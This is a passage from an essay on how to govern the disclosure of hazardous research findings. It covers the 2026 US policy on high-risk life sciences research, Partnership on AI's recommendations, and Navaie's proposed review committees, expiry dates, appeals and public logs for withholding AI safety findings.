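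The policy finally appeared in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. Those consequences can include an information hazard. Work that might fall into this category goes to a single independent review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days.

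Several of its rules address the weaknesses of 2012. Researchers must assess their projects before they apply for money, and keep assessing them afterwards. If work unexpectedly proves dangerous, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. A researcher or institution that makes a false declaration can lose federal funding for up to five years.

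The line itself is less clear. The earlier rules relied partly on lists of agents, while the new one depends on what an experiment might do. That covers an unlisted virus, but it leaves researchers to judge what "could potentially" happen. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter rules feared the vague wording would complicate matters. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave the agency 120 days to write its own detailed rules and kept projects that officials had already flagged paused until those rules were ready.

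Publication gets much lighter treatment. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, states that the policy is not meant to hinder the publication of basic or applied research. Editors "could consider" reviewing risky papers more strictly than usual, but they don't have to.

Refusing a grant avoids having to hide something that already exists, but it works only on people who need the grant. The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research only encourages institutions without federal money, which would include an AI company, to follow similar procedures. It leaves further controls on private research to a working group. The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk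 life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for monitoring on AI, not a ban.

### Committees for AI findings

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. A strong majority thought that institutions in the field should review work for possible harms before publication. Respondents placed high trust in scientific and international organizations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries. The results, published in 2021, come from a smaller field, before the public had chatbots, so they are more a historical record than a guide to current opinion.

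Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, published six recommendations the same year in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It advised researchers to include more information about risks in their papers and to make discussion of consequences normal. It said research leaders should consider harms earlier in a project and praise people who point them out. It also advised conferences to make considering harms part of peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns. Most of these recommendations would improve habits but would not settle who makes the final decision about whether to publish.

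Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that researchers who want to withhold something as hazardous convene a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. Claims used to justify releasing a system would need a standing body that keeps minutes.

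The committee would have to complete and sign a form with five elements:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether editing the material or limiting access would reduce the danger
- how much to disclose, on a scale from full publication through edited release and controlled access to delayed release
- a date or condition for looking at the decision again

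If any element is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record that the researchers had withheld something, what kind of thing it was, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering it, and the signers' names.

This would make it harder for a company to pass off a commercial secret as a public service, because someone from outside would have to sign a description of the threat. It would do little about the unilateralist's curse in its usual form, because the committee meets only when researchers want to withhold a finding. An author who wrongly thinks a finding is harmless would publish it without calling the committee. AI laboratories could partly fix this, as the biology policy does, by having a reviewer check a random sample of the papers whose authors saw no danger.

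The committee is also small. If members erred independently and decided by majority vote, a committee of three would make the wrong decision in the earlier example 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a committee of five. But their errors won't be independent, because the lead researcher is one of the three and will supply most of the information to the other two.

Finding outsiders may also be difficult. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, and one person coded it, but it suggests that the field has little practice in this kind of review. Navaie tested the scoring system for research quality on eight papers but did not test the committees, and acknowledges that a laboratory adopting the rules alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. Conferences, regulators or large customers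 could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same evidence from everyone. The voluntary review of cryptography papers around 1980 worked without such pressure, but its participants were academics who were not competing to sell a product.

### Reasons, expiry dates, appeals and a public record

Whoever decides, four safeguards could make the decision easier to correct. They are not equally strong, and each depends on how people apply it.

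Written reasons are useful and take little effort to produce. George Davida received a secrecy order that gave no reason, so he had nothing to rebut. The biosecurity board's written reasons let outsiders see that the vote on Fouchier's paper depended on how lethal the virus was, which further evidence could help to answer. Because a full explanation may reveal the dangerous information, a committee can write a complete version for people allowed to see the finding and a short one for everyone else. Even reasons that only a few people read have some value, because a reviewer can check five years later whether the feared misuse was ever realistic.

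Expiry dates limit secrecy less than they seem to. Secrecy orders on patents run for a year at a time, but the Patent Office rescinded fewer than one in a hundred in fiscal 2024. Many of the inventions may still deserve protection, but an agency that renews its own orders has little reason to check carefully. Expiry dates work better if renewal requires new evidence and the agreement of someone who didn't make the original decision. For an AI finding, the period should be months, since rivals may find the same thing that soon. It could also end when a specific event occurs, such as when a repair is finished or someone else publishes the same result.

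An appeal needs a deadline for a reply. The State Department left Daniel Bernstein's appeal unanswered. Navaie would let people challenge a restriction before a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision. Where there are enough experts, replacing all the members would be better, because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. Appeals also favor openness, because a committee can release a finding it wrongly withheld, but nobody can take back one it wrongly published. Anyone who objects to publication therefore needs a short waiting period before release to appeal.

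A public record that something is withheld supports the other safeguards, because people can't challenge a restriction they have never heard of. People could also see whether a company withheld two findings last year and 40 this year, and researchers with a good reason could ask for access. The drawback is an attention hazard. Rivals who read the entry "attack on a widely used cipher, withheld until June" would learn where to look and roughly how long they had.

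The log can reveal less if its categories are broad and its entries are published in batches every few months, so that no single date points to a discovery. A laboratory that logs several minor restrictions every quarter also draws little attention when it adds a serious one, but an entry would stand out in a log that had been empty for three years. In the rare case where revealing that a finding exists would be dangerous, the committee could delay the public entry and give it at once to an outside auditor. The auditor would publish it on a fixed date unless a new committee agreed to a further delay.
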